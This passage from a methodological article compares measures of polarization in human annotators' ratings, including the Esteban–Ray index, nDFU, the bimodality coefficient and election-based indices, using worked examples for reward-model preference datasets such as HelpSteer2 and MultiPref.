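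Annotator data rarely suit this method. The density estimate spreads each observation over a neighbourhood whose width, by the paper's rule of thumb, is about 4.7 standard deviations divided by the square root of the sample size when α = 1. This neighbourhood is narrow for the paper's income samples, which range from about 1,800 to 66,000 observations. With ten annotators, it is about 1.5 standard deviations wide, enough to merge two opposing groups into one peak. Ratings on a five-point scale have no density to estimate. As the neighbourhood narrows, the estimate forms taller spikes at the five ratings, and the score grows without limit. The method would suit slider ratings from hundreds of people on the same response, but none of the main preference datasets provides these.

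### Does a shared rating make a group?

In the economic work, identification meant a sense of belonging together. Duclos and colleagues wanted to explain "organized, large-scale social unrest", such as strikes and revolts, which requires some of that sense. Annotators usually work alone. Two people who both rate a response 2 may object to entirely different things in it, and their agreement doesn't lead them to act together.

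The formula can still work without the psychological assumptions if we treat π^α as a measure of concentration. Concentration matters to a developer because many people with the same opinion of a response are easier to serve together than the same number with scattered opinions. A high score then describes the shape of one item's histogram, and it is the same whether people stay on the same sides across items or regroup each time.

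Duclos and colleagues sketch a version that could tell the two cases apart. It defines groups by one characteristic and measures alienation by another:

P = Σ_j Σ_k n_j^(1+α) n_k Δ_jk,

where n_j is the share of people in group j and Δ_jk is the alienation between groups j and k. They had ethnic, religious and regional groups in mind. For annotators, the groups could be camps found across many items, and Δ_jk the gap between two camps' average ratings of the response in question. Duclos and colleagues did not derive this formula from axioms, but it fits the problem better than treating everyone who gave the same rating as a group.

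### Unequal steps and merged categories

Like variance, the index assumes equal steps between ratings, because it uses the distance |y_i − y_j|. An even split between 2 and 4 therefore scores the same as one between 3 and 5, even if only the first divides annotators over whether the response is usable. An analyst who thinks disagreement stops getting worse beyond a certain distance can let f level off there. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol point out that this change violates only the axiom about moving outward.

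The number of categories affects the Esteban–Ray index much more than it affects the average gap. Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B on a five-label scale. Three strongly prefer A, two slightly prefer A, two slightly prefer B and three strongly prefer B. Merging the strong and slight labels for each response leaves five annotators who prefer A and five who prefer B.

| Measure | Five labels | Merged into three labels |
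|---|---|---|
| Average gap (α = 0), share of its maximum | 92% | 100% |
| Esteban–Ray index (α = 1), share of its maximum | 49% | 100% |
| Entropy | 1.97 bits | 1 bit |

The annotators' views are the same in both columns. With five labels, the index treats strong and slight supporters of A as separate groups that feel some alienation from each other, and merging the labels combines them into one group. If annotators use a slider and no two choose exactly the same position, each is a separate group. The index with α = 1 is then the α = 0 value divided by the number of annotators, so it contains no information about clustering.

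Fine scales therefore require some grouping. Esteban, Gradín and Ray (2007), in *An Extension of a Measure of Polarization*, adapted the index to populations grouped into intervals. An earlier version of their method could find suitable groups in the data, but Duclos and colleagues note that the analyst still had to choose the number of groups beforehand. For annotator ratings, it is safest to choose the grouping before computing any scores, then repeat the calculation with a finer and a coarser grouping.

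### Lone dissenters and the choice of α

A higher α gives more weight to large groups, which can make the index more sensitive to a lone dissenter. When nine annotators rate a response 5 and one rates it 1, the index with α = 1 is 0.36, higher than the 0.32 for ten annotators spread evenly over the scale. The nine contribute 0.324 of the 0.36 through their antagonism toward the one, who contributes the other 0.036. Raising α to 1.6 strengthens the majority's identification, so the response with one dissenter rises from 36% to 47% of the maximum possible score, while the even spread falls from 32% to 18%.

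With so few annotators, one careless click can therefore look like moderate polarization. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with its polarization index for annotators' ratings. Models trained to predict the index gave values of only about 0.4 to items whose true value was close to 1. The paper suggests that this happened because such items were rare in training and because a few annotators far from the majority can inflate the index.

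No theorem determines a single value of α, so Duclos and colleagues treat polarization as a partial ordering, in which one population is clearly more polarized than another only if it scores higher at every permitted value of α. An analyst can apply the same rule to responses by computing the index at, say, 0.25, 1 and 1.6 and leaving two responses unranked if their order changes.

### Preference labels

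There seems to be no published application of the Esteban–Ray index to the preference labels that train reward models. For plain choices between two responses, little is lost. If a share p of annotators prefers A, the index is

p(1 − p)[p^α + (1 − p)^α]

times the distance between the two options. With α = 1 the bracket equals 1, and the index is exactly half its value at α = 0. At every permitted α, it rises steadily as the split approaches 50–50, so it ranks items in the same order as the minority's share, the pairwise disagreement rate or entropy. Two options leave no room for a middle, and polarization and dispersion are then the same thing.

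The index could add information when annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses five such labels, from a strong preference for response A to a strong preference for response B, and measures disagreement with entropy, Gini impurity (the chance that two random labels differ) and pairwise disagreement. None of these measures takes the order of the labels into account, so an item whose labels split evenly between strong and slight preferences for A scores the same as one whose labels split evenly between strong preferences for A and for B. The Esteban–Ray index with α = 1 is 0.25 for the first item and 1 for the second. *Artificial Hivemind* also computes entropy after merging the five labels into three, which distinguishes these two items but discards the strength of preference.

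The nearest published use of the Esteban–Ray index is on app-store ratings. In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) computed the index from the star ratings in 17,012 English-language reviews of six AI apps.

| App | 1-star reviews | 5-star reviews | Index, α = 1 | Index, α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33.7% | 46.3% | 0.652 | 0.372 |
| Gemini | 26.6% | 50.2% | 0.586 | 0.337 |
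| ChatGPT | 20.7% | 62.3% | 0.582 | 0.384 |
| Claude | 32.3% | 40.2% | 0.565 | 0.296 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16.6% | 62.8% | 0.506 | 0.335 |
| DeepSeek | 16.7% | 55.1% | 0.467 | 0.279 |

Perplexity has the highest index at α = 1 and ChatGPT has the highest at α = 1.6. ChatGPT ranks higher at the larger α because 62% of its reviews share a single rating, and Copilot overtakes Claude for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues write that Claude has the highest index at both values, but in their figures it ranks fourth at α = 1 and fifth at α = 1.6. They also describe both columns as scaled to a maximum of 1, but the figures for α = 1.6 fit a K of 1, which gives a maximum of only 0.66. Apps can therefore be compared within a column but not across columns.

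The study treats stars as ordinal in its significance tests but as equally spaced in the index. Unlike annotators, its reviewers chose whether to write, and people with strong opinions are more likely to do so. The team also dropped reviews of fewer than ten words. These made up 66% of the reviews left after language filtering and were disproportionately praise. A high index for an app therefore partly reflects who wrote a long review. A reward model developer can limit this distortion by assigning responses to annotators at random.

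## Choosing a measure by scoring the same ratings several ways

With α = 1, the Esteban–Ray index gives one dissenter among ten a higher score than an even spread of opinion, so a high score does not prove that annotators form two groups. Checking whether the histogram of ratings has a second peak is more direct. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* includes a clear example, in which six annotators judged whether a tweet joking that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day was offensive. Three chose the lowest of the three ratings and three chose the highest.

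### Two peak-based measures

Normalized distance from unimodality, or nDFU, measures how sharply a histogram rises again after falling from its main peak. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, developed it to find comments whose toxicity ratings split the annotators. Let m be the most common rating and f_m the share of annotators who gave it. If the histogram has a single peak, the shares never increase on the way from m to either end of the scale, and nDFU is 0. Otherwise

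nDFU = (largest increase from one rating to the next, moving away from m) / f_m.

Suppose four of twenty annotators rate a response 1 and the other sixteen rate it 5. The main peak is at 5, with a 0.8 share of the ratings. The share falls to 0 at ratings 4, 3 and 2, then rises by 0.2 at rating 1, so nDFU is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An even split between ratings 1 and 5 gives an nDFU of 1, the maximum.

Anyone programming the measure should use the formula in Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, with 0 as the minimum. The algorithm in the 2024 paper skips the lowest rating, so it gives 0 for this response but 0.25 for its mirror image, with sixteen 1s and four 5s. The 2024 paper also gives uniform histograms as an example of the maximum score, although its formula gives them 0.

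nDFU counts only the largest single step up from one rating to the next, so a second peak that builds up gradually gets a low score. Suppose eight annotators rate a response 1, nobody rates it 2, and two, four and six rate it 3, 4 and 5. The largest step is two people, so nDFU is 2/8 = 0.25. If the twelve who rated it 3 or higher were instead split evenly between 4 and 5, the largest step would be six people and nDFU would be 0.75. The number of categories therefore matters too, especially for slider ratings, where a finer grouping can break one large step into several small ones.

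The bimodality coefficient, which the statistician Warren Sarle introduced, uses two summary statistics instead of the steps in the histogram:

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

To compute the bimodality coefficient, the analyst first subtracts the mean from each rating and divides by the standard deviation. Skewness is the average cube of these standardized ratings, and kurtosis is their average fourth power. Some software subtracts 3 from kurtosis, which the analyst must add back. If half the ratings are at one value and half at another, every rating is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so kurtosis is 1, its lowest possible value, and the coefficient is also 1. A single peak with long, symmetric tails has a high kurtosis and therefore a low coefficient. MathWorks' *Bimodality Coefficient Calculation with Matlab* gives the usual cutoff of 5/9, or about 0.56, which is the value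 for a continuous uniform distribution. Analysts take anything higher as a sign of two or more peaks.

### Five histograms and five rankings

The table shows the values of five measures for five histograms, each with twenty ratings on a 1-to-5 scale. The Esteban–Ray index uses α = 1, and the bimodality coefficient has no small-sample correction.

| Histogram | Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Esteban–Ray | nDFU | Bimodality coefficient |
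|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opposite extremes | 10, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: neighbouring ratings | 0, 0, 10, 10, 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C: even spread | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| D: distant minority | 4, 0, 0, 0, 16 | 0.72 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| E: single peak | 1, 4, 10, 4, 1 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

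No two measures rank the histograms in the same order. A developer with time to review only one of these responses would choose C using entropy, but A using variance, the Esteban–Ray index or nDFU. The bimodality coefficient would leave a three-way tie.

Entropy is highest for C, the even spread, because its labels are the hardest to guess. It is nearly twice as high for E as for A, even though most annotators in E are at or near the middle and those in A are as far apart as the scale allows. Entropy also gives A and B the same score because it ignores the order of the labels.

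Variance and the Esteban–Ray index are both highest for A, D and C, but the index separates these three much more. D has 1.3 times the variance of C and twice its index, because sixteen people in D share a rating and nobody in C shares one with more than three others. Variance is higher for E than for B, because a few people in E hold distant views. The index is almost the same for B and E (0.250 and 0.248), because B's two groups are large enough to offset the short distance between them.

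nDFU picks out the two histograms with a gap and gives 0 to the rest. It therefore works as a detector of separate groups and says nothing about how much the other annotators disagree. It also takes no account of how wide the gap is. If the upper group in A moved from 5 to 3, nDFU would still be 1, while the Esteban–Ray index would fall by half. If that group moved one step further, to 2, nDFU would drop from 1 to 0, because the two groups would then form a single peak. Small changes can also create a peak. When one annotator in C moves from 2 to 1, nDFU goes from 0 to 0.2.

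The bimodality coefficient is 1 for A, B and D. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the distance between the groups, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 gets the same score as one between 1 and 5. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima make this objection to kurtosis in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments* (2021). When people use only two ratings, the size of the minority doesn't affect the coefficient either, because skewness² + 1 then equals kurtosis.

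The cutoff of 5/9 is also unreliable on short scales. The even spread has a coefficient of 0.59, so the test indicates two or more peaks in a flat histogram. The usual correction for small samples lowers the coefficient to 0.45, which is below the cutoff. Neither version handles lopsided ratings well. If thirteen annotators rate a response 5, five rate it 4 and two rate it 3, the coefficient is 0.77 without the correction and 0.65 with it. Both are above the cutoff, although the histogram has only one peak. Ratings of good responses often look like this, so the coefficient is a poor choice for annotator data.

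Differences like these are common. In *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026) scored every possible distribution of 100 people over five ratings, which gave about 2.3 million distributions after removing mirror images. They compared measures using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of distributions that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The Esteban–Ray index with α = 1.6 had a tau below 0.4 with most of the other measures.

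They also proposed their own measure, which defines polarization as the least effort needed to bring everyone to one position. The simplest version counts the fewest steps that annotators would have to move, in total, to meet at a single rating. The total is 40 steps for A, 24 for C, 16 for D, 12 for E and 10 for B. The even spread (C) scores higher than the distant minority (D) because only four people in D would have to move. Variance and the Esteban–Ray index rank these two in the opposite order. More general versions give extra weight to large groups and long moves.

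### Comparison with expert judgments

A survey of specialists is one test of which measure fits the ordinary idea of polarization. Koudenburg and colleagues showed fifteen histograms to 60 researchers who study the subject. Each histogram contained about 100 opinions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers scored its polarization from 0 to 100. They first saw two examples of unanimous opinion, scored 0, and one of an even split between the extremes, scored 100.

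Pavlopoulos and Likas found a Pearson correlation of 0.90 between nDFU and the average expert scores, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The older version, which does not divide by the height of the main peak, had a correlation of 0.89. This is a strong result, though it rests on only fifteen histograms. They then repeated the comparison with random subgroups of three to fifty experts, and the correlation stayed high but became less stable in the smallest subgroups. This shows that a few experts are enough to establish the benchmark. It does not support their conclusion that nDFU works even when an item has ten or fewer annotations, because each histogram still contained about 100 opinions.

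Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos call nDFU undefined for two annotators and of little use for three. For example, if three annotators rate a response 1, 3 and 5, each rating is its own peak and nDFU is 1, but if they rate it 2, 3 and 4, nDFU is 0.

Aranda and colleagues used the same fifteen histograms to test several other measures.

| Measure | Kendall's tau with the expert ranking |
|---|---|
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0.8 | 0.89 |
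| Minimal effort, best version | 0.89 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.77 |
| Van der Eijk's measure | 0.67 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 | 0.52 |

Van der Eijk's measure divides a histogram into layers and scores the agreement in each. A tau of 0.89 means that the measure orders about 99 of the 105 pairs of histograms as the experts do, while 0.52 means about 80. The high score for minimal effort is somewhat inflated, because the team tuned its two parameters to match these same experts as closely as possible. These figures also can't be compared with nDFU's 0.90, which is a different kind of correlation. Still, the gap between the two Esteban–Ray results is a good reason to avoid α = 1.6 unless an analyst has a particular need for it.

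The measures still rank some histograms differently, as two from the survey show. In the first, the counts from 1 to 5 are 40, 11, 28, 19 and 2, so the second peak is at the neutral rating. In the second, they are 7, 38, 8, 37 and 10, with two moderate groups on opposite sides of neutral. Variance is slightly higher for the first (1.52 against 1.43), and so is the Esteban–Ray index with α = 1 (0.38 against 0.37). But nDFU is much higher for the second (0.76 against 0.43).

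Koudenburg and colleagues also expected people to see the second histogram as more polarized, because its groups are for and against something. Their index adds up the share of pairs on opposite sides of neutral, with more weight for pairs further apart. They chose the weights to fit the experts' scores. The index gives 29 for the first histogram and 51 for the second, and it typically differs from the experts' scores by 7.6 points across all fifteen histograms. The error on new histograms could be larger, because they fitted the weights to these same ones. When they included pairs on the same side of neutral, the best weight for those pairs was zero.

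The scale determines whether this matters for annotators. Labels that run from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other have a natural neutral point, the tie, and people on opposite sides of it disagree about which response should win. A helpfulness rating of 3 out of 5 is not neutral in that way, so an analyst has no reason to treat a split between 2 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 5. Aranda and colleagues object that the index is always zero when one side is empty, even if opinions range from neutral to strong agreement. For preference labels, zero may be the right answer, since nobody in that case prefers the losing response.

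Of the experts whose explanations could be classified, 77% mentioned clustering, 43% extreme positions, 39% distance and only 16% balance between the groups. nDFU reflects clustering and balance. It matches the experts well on these histograms even though it leaves out distance and extremity, which many of them considered important.

Toxicity data provide some evidence that nDFU is useful in practice. Pavlopoulos and Likas trained classifiers on majority labels and tested them separately on comments with zero and nonzero nDFU. On news-site comments, the chance that the classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random civil one was 92% when nDFU was zero and 71% when it was nonzero. The drop was much smaller in the other two datasets, from 84% to 79% and from 75% to 73%. Comments with high entropy or variance might be just as hard to classify, so the test does not show that a peak-based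 measure is necessary.

### Why a two-way choice hides camps

Most reward models learn from choices between two responses, and for these choices the measures barely differ. The next table gives the scores when ten annotators split 9–1, 7–3 and 5–5. For variance and the Esteban–Ray index, the two options count as one step apart.

| Measure | 9–1 | 7–3 | 5–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
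| Variance | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| nDFU, with a tie option that nobody chose | 0.11 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every measure in the table except the bimodality coefficient depends only on the minority's share, p. nDFU equals p/(1 − p), but without a tie option the two labels are next to each other, so nDFU is always 0.

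As with the necklace question, a 7–3 split can come from two firm camps or from a shared mild preference, so any measure that uses only the label distribution must give both the same score. Koudenburg and colleagues mention a related criticism that two-way questions in opinion research exaggerate polarization by forcing people with mild or mixed views to take a side.

Graded labels recover part of the missing information. Suppose the ten annotators can also say whether their preference is strong or slight, on a scale from −2 to 2. If all ten preferences are strong, the variance is 3.36. If all ten are slight, it is 0.84. nDFU is 0.43 in both cases, so the analyst also needs a measure, such as variance, that takes the distance between labels into account. People who see almost no difference between two responses, and choose nearly at random, should mostly report slight preferences. Strong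 preferences on both sides are therefore evidence of a real division, though not proof, because some people habitually use the ends of a scale.

Having the same annotators judge many items gives much better evidence. Suppose all the items pose the same kind of choice, such as a long answer against a short one. Two people who each pick the long answer 70% of the time at random will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items on average. Their chance of agreeing on all of twenty items is about 1 in 54,000, so a pair that does almost certainly shares a preference. With only three items, the chance is about one in five, so agreement is weak evidence.

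Group attributes can help when annotators share few items. Pavlopoulos and Likas look for comments where nDFU is above zero across all annotators but zero within each group. One such comment described homosexuality and being transgender as deviations from normal behaviour. LGBTQ annotators found it toxic, but a control group did not. The method works only if someone has recorded the relevant attribute. The score alone does not explain why the poles exist, according to the nDFU software's documentation on PyPI, the Python package index. Small groups also make the condition too easy to meet, since a few ratings can form a single peak by chance.

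### How often real ratings look split

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts split ratings in two of the main preference datasets as part of its case for a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores. For HelpSteer2, it uses the individual annotations, which range from 0 to 4. For MultiPref, it converts the five preference labels to numbers from −2 to 2.

| Dataset and question | Wide disagreement | Separated clusters | Low–high split |
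|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 43.5% | 28.2% | 24.3% |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | 42.0% | 27.8% | 24.2% |
| MultiPref, overall preference | 45.6% | 37.2% | 11.4% |
| MultiPref, helpfulness | 42.8% | 34.4% | 9.9% |

"Wide disagreement" means different things in the two datasets. In HelpSteer2, it means the highest and lowest ratings are at least 2 points apart, such as a 2 and a 4. In MultiPref, it means at least one annotator preferred each response, even if only slightly. The description of the results gives no exact cutoffs for the last two columns, so readers cannot convert the rates to nDFU or compare them closely between datasets.

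Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreement is often clustered or polarized, not just small variation around a mean. Large differences are common, and a reward model that learns only the average rating will miss a gap of 2 points or more on over two-fifths of HelpSteer2's responses. But the figures are weak evidence that annotators form like-minded groups. With only three to five annotators per item, a "cluster" is often one person, and some gaps will appear by chance even when opinion has a single broad peak.

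Correctness should depend less on taste than helpfulness does, yet the HelpSteer2 rates are almost the same for both. Some of the splits are therefore probably mistakes, or differences in how severely annotators punish an error. Wang and colleagues argue that clustering is stronger on subjective questions, and they point out that annotators agreed completely on harmlessness for 87% of MultiPref's pairs. That could also happen if both responses were usually harmless.

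### Matching the measure to the purpose

Public opinion researchers have not settled on one measure either. *SimPol* (2026), a study of political beliefs in Europe, draws on earlier work that distinguished nine senses of polarization. The same opinions can become more polarized in one sense and less in another. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of opinion change, concludes that a single measure for every purpose is unlikely to emerge. For annotator data, the choice of measure depends mainly on what the developer wants to find out.

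| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether other annotators would reproduce the labels | Krippendorff's alpha | Does not show how divided people are |
| Estimate how unpredictable a choice is | Entropy | Ignores the order of ratings |
| Estimate how far apart ratings are | Average gap or variance | Can be the same for a broad range and two camps |
| Rank responses by how far large groups stand apart | Esteban–Ray index, α of 0.8 to 1 | Depends on the categories and can overstate a lone dissenter |
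| Find responses with separate groups of ratings | nDFU | Ignores distance and is unreliable with few annotators |
| Find pairs where people firmly prefer different responses | Koudenburg and colleagues' index, on graded preferences | Weights come from only fifteen histograms |
| Find annotators who side together | Agreement between annotators across many items | Needs many shared items |

A developer with at least ten ratings per response could choose responses for human review by making a shortlist with nDFU and then ranking the shortlist by the Esteban–Ray index. nDFU removes responses whose ratings are evenly spread or have a single peak. The Esteban–Ray index then ranks a split between 1 and 5 above one between 1 and 3, which nDFU cannot do.

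## Finding camps of annotators and linking them to social groups

Suppose two datasets each have twenty annotators answering yes or no to ten items, and every item splits them 10–10. In the bloc dataset, the same ten people always vote together against the other ten, and each bloc says yes to five items. In the coin-flip dataset, a new random set of ten people says yes to each item. In both datasets, entropy is 1 bit for every item and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.05.

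Only a record of who gave each label can separate the two, as with the earlier ten annotators who split five to five on every item. Counting how often each pair of annotators agrees reveals the camps. These counts don't measure how much of the disagreement the camps account for, but some indices from research on elections do.

### One centre or two

*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) studies voters who rank candidates from best to worst. The voters could also be annotators who rank several responses to one prompt. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates they put in opposite orders. With m candidates, the maximum distance is M = m(m − 1)/2, which occurs when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

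The agreement index is the absolute difference between the share of voters who prefer one candidate and the share who prefer the other, averaged over all pairs of candidates. It is 0 when voters split evenly on every pair, so it cannot distinguish two opposed camps from a complete mixture of opinion.

The other two indices can. They start from the single ranking with the smallest total distance to all the votes, which is called the Kemeny ranking, and write κ₁ for that total. Next they allow two central rankings, count each voter's distance to the nearer one, and write κ₂ for the smallest total that any two rankings can achieve. κ₃, κ₄ and so on work the same way. For n voters,

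polarization = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (nM),

diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + … + κₙ/n) / (nM).

Polarization is high if the voters form two opposed camps, because one central ranking fits badly and two fit perfectly. Diversity is high if opinions vary in many directions, because a second central ranking helps only a little and even a third or fourth doesn't bring the total close to zero.

| Electorate | Agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
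|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same ranking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal halves give opposite rankings | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every possible ranking is equally common | 0 | Above 0.5 | 0.23 with eight candidates |

The last value is above zero because a complete mixture contains the reverse of every ranking, and two opposite centres fit the voters somewhat better than one. Faliszewski and colleagues report that the value shrinks as candidates are added, to 0.13 with 20 and 0.024 with 500. Annotators rank far fewer responses than that, and the index for a complete mixture is 0.39 with four responses and 0.56 with three. A score of 0.5 on three responses is therefore no evidence of camps.

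Finding even one Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one quickly as the number of candidates grows. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore search only among the rankings that voters gave, and prove that this at most doubles an algorithm's worst-case error factor. Annotation projects rarely need this shortcut. Four responses have only 24 possible rankings and 276 pairs of rankings, which a laptop can check in an instant, but eight responses have about 813 million pairs.

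### Yes-or-no votes

The newer version of the indices fits most preference datasets better because they contain choices between two responses. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, consider voters who say yes or no to each candidate. An annotation project can treat each item as a candidate and "prefers response A" as a yes. The distance between two people is the number of items on which they answered differently. The best single centre is now easy to find because it is the majority answer to each item, but the best two centres are still hard to find, so the team approximates them with standard clustering methods.

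In the opening example, a centre is a sheet of ten answers. In both datasets, any single sheet differs from ten annotators' answers on every item, which is 100 of the 200 labels. With two sheets, the number of mismatched labels falls to zero in the bloc dataset but only to a little over 60 in the coin-flip dataset.

| | Blocs | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per item | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | −0.05 |
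| Labels that contradict the best single sheet | 100 | 100 |
| Labels that contradict the nearer of the best two sheets | 0 | A little over 60 |
| Polarization from one and two centres | 1 | About 0.4 |
| Pairwise polarization | 1 | 0.38 |

These counts matter for a reward model, because a single reward model also names one winner per item. However well a developer trains it, its winners contradict at least half of the labels in both datasets. A second model could in principle recover all of the lost labels in the bloc dataset. (Training separate models for separate camps has costs of its own, which come up later.)

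A score of 0.4 is high for pure chance, partly because there are only twenty people. An arbitrary division into ten and ten already cuts the contradicted labels from 10 per item to 8.3 on average, because the majority answer in each half fits that half slightly better than a common answer does. The rest comes from searching 524,287 ways to divide twenty people into two groups, some of which fit well by luck when there are only ten items. More items reduce this luck, but the score for coin flips settles near 0.2, not 0. An analyst should compare a real score with the score for the same labels after shuffling them among the annotators within each item.

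Pairwise polarization, the last row of the table, avoids the search. It is the standard deviation of the distances between all pairs of voters, scaled to a maximum of 1. In a polarized electorate any two people are either very close or very far apart, so the distances vary widely. Faliszewski and colleagues tested their three polarization indices on elections with 60 voters and 60 candidates. Elections with two opposed parties scored 1.00 on each index, and elections with votes decided by coin flips scored between 0.05 and 0.18. Elections with three parties that had nothing in common scored only 0.33 to 0.63, because the indices are designed to detect exactly two camps. An analyst who suspects three camps should also compare two centres with three.

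Strong polarization was rare in the real votes the team collected, which included participatory budgets, music competitions and comments on Pol.is, an online deliberation platform. Most of these votes showed very low polarization and more diversity than agreement. Preference labels could be different, but this result is a reason to expect scattered opinions more often than two distinct camps.

### Finding the response that divides people

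Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, score how divisive each option is, which can be used to find the responses that cause division in a set of rankings. They define subgroups by the votes themselves, so they need no information about who the voters are.

To score response A, the analyst picks another response, B, and splits people by whether they prefer A or B. The analyst then computes A's average Borda score, the share of other responses that A beats, within each group. The gap between the two averages measures how differently the groups rate A overall. The analyst repeats this with every other response in place of B and averages the gaps. Before averaging, the analyst can multiply each gap by [4s(1 − s)]^α, where s is the share of people who prefer A to B. With α = 0, the sizes of the groups don't matter. With α = 1, an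 even split counts most, and Colley and colleagues show that the result can be read as an Esteban–Ray index of the positions people gave A.

One of their examples, retold for ten annotators and six responses, shows how much α matters:

- One annotator ranks the responses C, A, D, F, E, B.
- Four rank them B, A, D, F, E, C.
- Five rank them B, E, D, F, A, C.

With α = 0, B and C have the maximum score of 1, and A and E score 0.49. Nine of the ten annotators put B first and C last, so the scores of B and C come entirely from the one who does the opposite. With α = 1, A and E score highest at 0.41, and B and C score 0.36. Half of the annotators place A second and half place it fifth, so this setting gives the highest scores where annotators are evenly split. D and F score 0 at both settings because everyone puts them in the same places. A developer looking for overlooked minorities should use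 α = 0, and one looking for large camps should use α = 1.

These scores also have a baseline above zero. If every ranking is equally common, people who prefer A to B also rank A above any third response two times in three, while people who prefer B to A do so one time in three. Each response then scores (m + 1)/(3(m − 1)), which is 0.56 for four responses. (Colley and colleagues give the value as 1/(m − 1), which counts only the comparison with B and leaves out the third responses.)

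### Searching for two groups of annotators

The same comparison works between named groups, such as city and country dwellers, and most research on annotators has taken this route. In 2019 Sohail Akhtar, Valerio Basile and Viviana Patti proposed a polarization index for hate-speech labels that is high when two groups agree internally and disagree with each other. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, explain it in full. For yes-or-no labels, the agreement within any set of annotators is a = (2p − 1)², where p is the share who say yes. It is 1 when they are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. The index for an item is then

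P = ½(a₁ + a₂)(1 − a_all),

where a₁ and a₂ are the agreement within each group and a_all is the agreement among all the annotators together. If three annotators all say no and three others all say yes, P = 1. If one of the first three changes to yes, agreement in that group falls to 0.11, agreement overall rises to 0.11 and P drops to 0.49. (Anyone programming the index should follow the paper's worked examples, which match these figures. The printed formula for agreement has an extra "1 −" that would turn agreement into disagreement.)

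Without information about the annotators, the analyst can try every division into two groups and keep the one with the highest average P. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) did this for three sets of tweets in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*. Annotators agreed hardly any more within the groups than overall, although they should have agreed much more if the search had found real camps.

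| Tweets about | Agreement among all annotators | Within group 1 | Within group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Racism | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Homophobia | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The figures are kappas, and in the bloc dataset the within-group kappas would be 1. Classifiers trained on the separate groups' labels detected more hate speech, but this alone doesn't show that the groups are camps.

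The search is also biased toward very small groups, because a group of one has a perfect a₁ on every item. If six annotators answer by coin flip, P averages 0.24 for a fixed split into three and three, and 0.48 when one person is separated from the other five. An exhaustive search on such data would tend to isolate a single annotator and make the dataset look polarized. Setting a minimum group size or weighting the two groups by size would help.

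Fell, Akhtar and Basile (2021) also looked for perspectives in the labels. Among annotators of unknown background, they found groups that were especially sensitive to particular content, such as xenophobia, Islamophobia or homophobia. A camp can be interpreted by this sensitivity even if its members share no demographic trait.

### Attributing polarization to known groups

If the project has recorded annotators' characteristics, the analyst can check whether one of them explains the split. *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) proposes a statistic for this called apunim, short for "aposteriori unimodality". It builds on a test by Pavlopoulos and Likas for finding items whose nDFU is above zero across all annotators but exactly zero within every group. Such items almost never occur in real data, so apunim measures how far nDFU falls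 when annotators are split into groups.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Keep the items whose nDFU is above a threshold (0.2 in the experiments) and that people from at least two groups rated.
2. Compute nDFU for one group's ratings of each item, and average over the items. Call this P_group.
3. Divide each item's ratings at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, compute nDFU again, and average over items and many random divisions. Call this P_random.
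4. Compute apunim = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random).

The random groups are necessary because nDFU depends on the number of ratings, so comparing a group of five with all twenty annotators would be unfair. Averaging the item scores, instead of pooling all the ratings first, prevents opposite effects from cancelling out. Suppose women find one comment toxic and men find another one toxic. Women agree with each other on each comment, and so do men, but pooling the two comments would give each sex's ratings two peaks.

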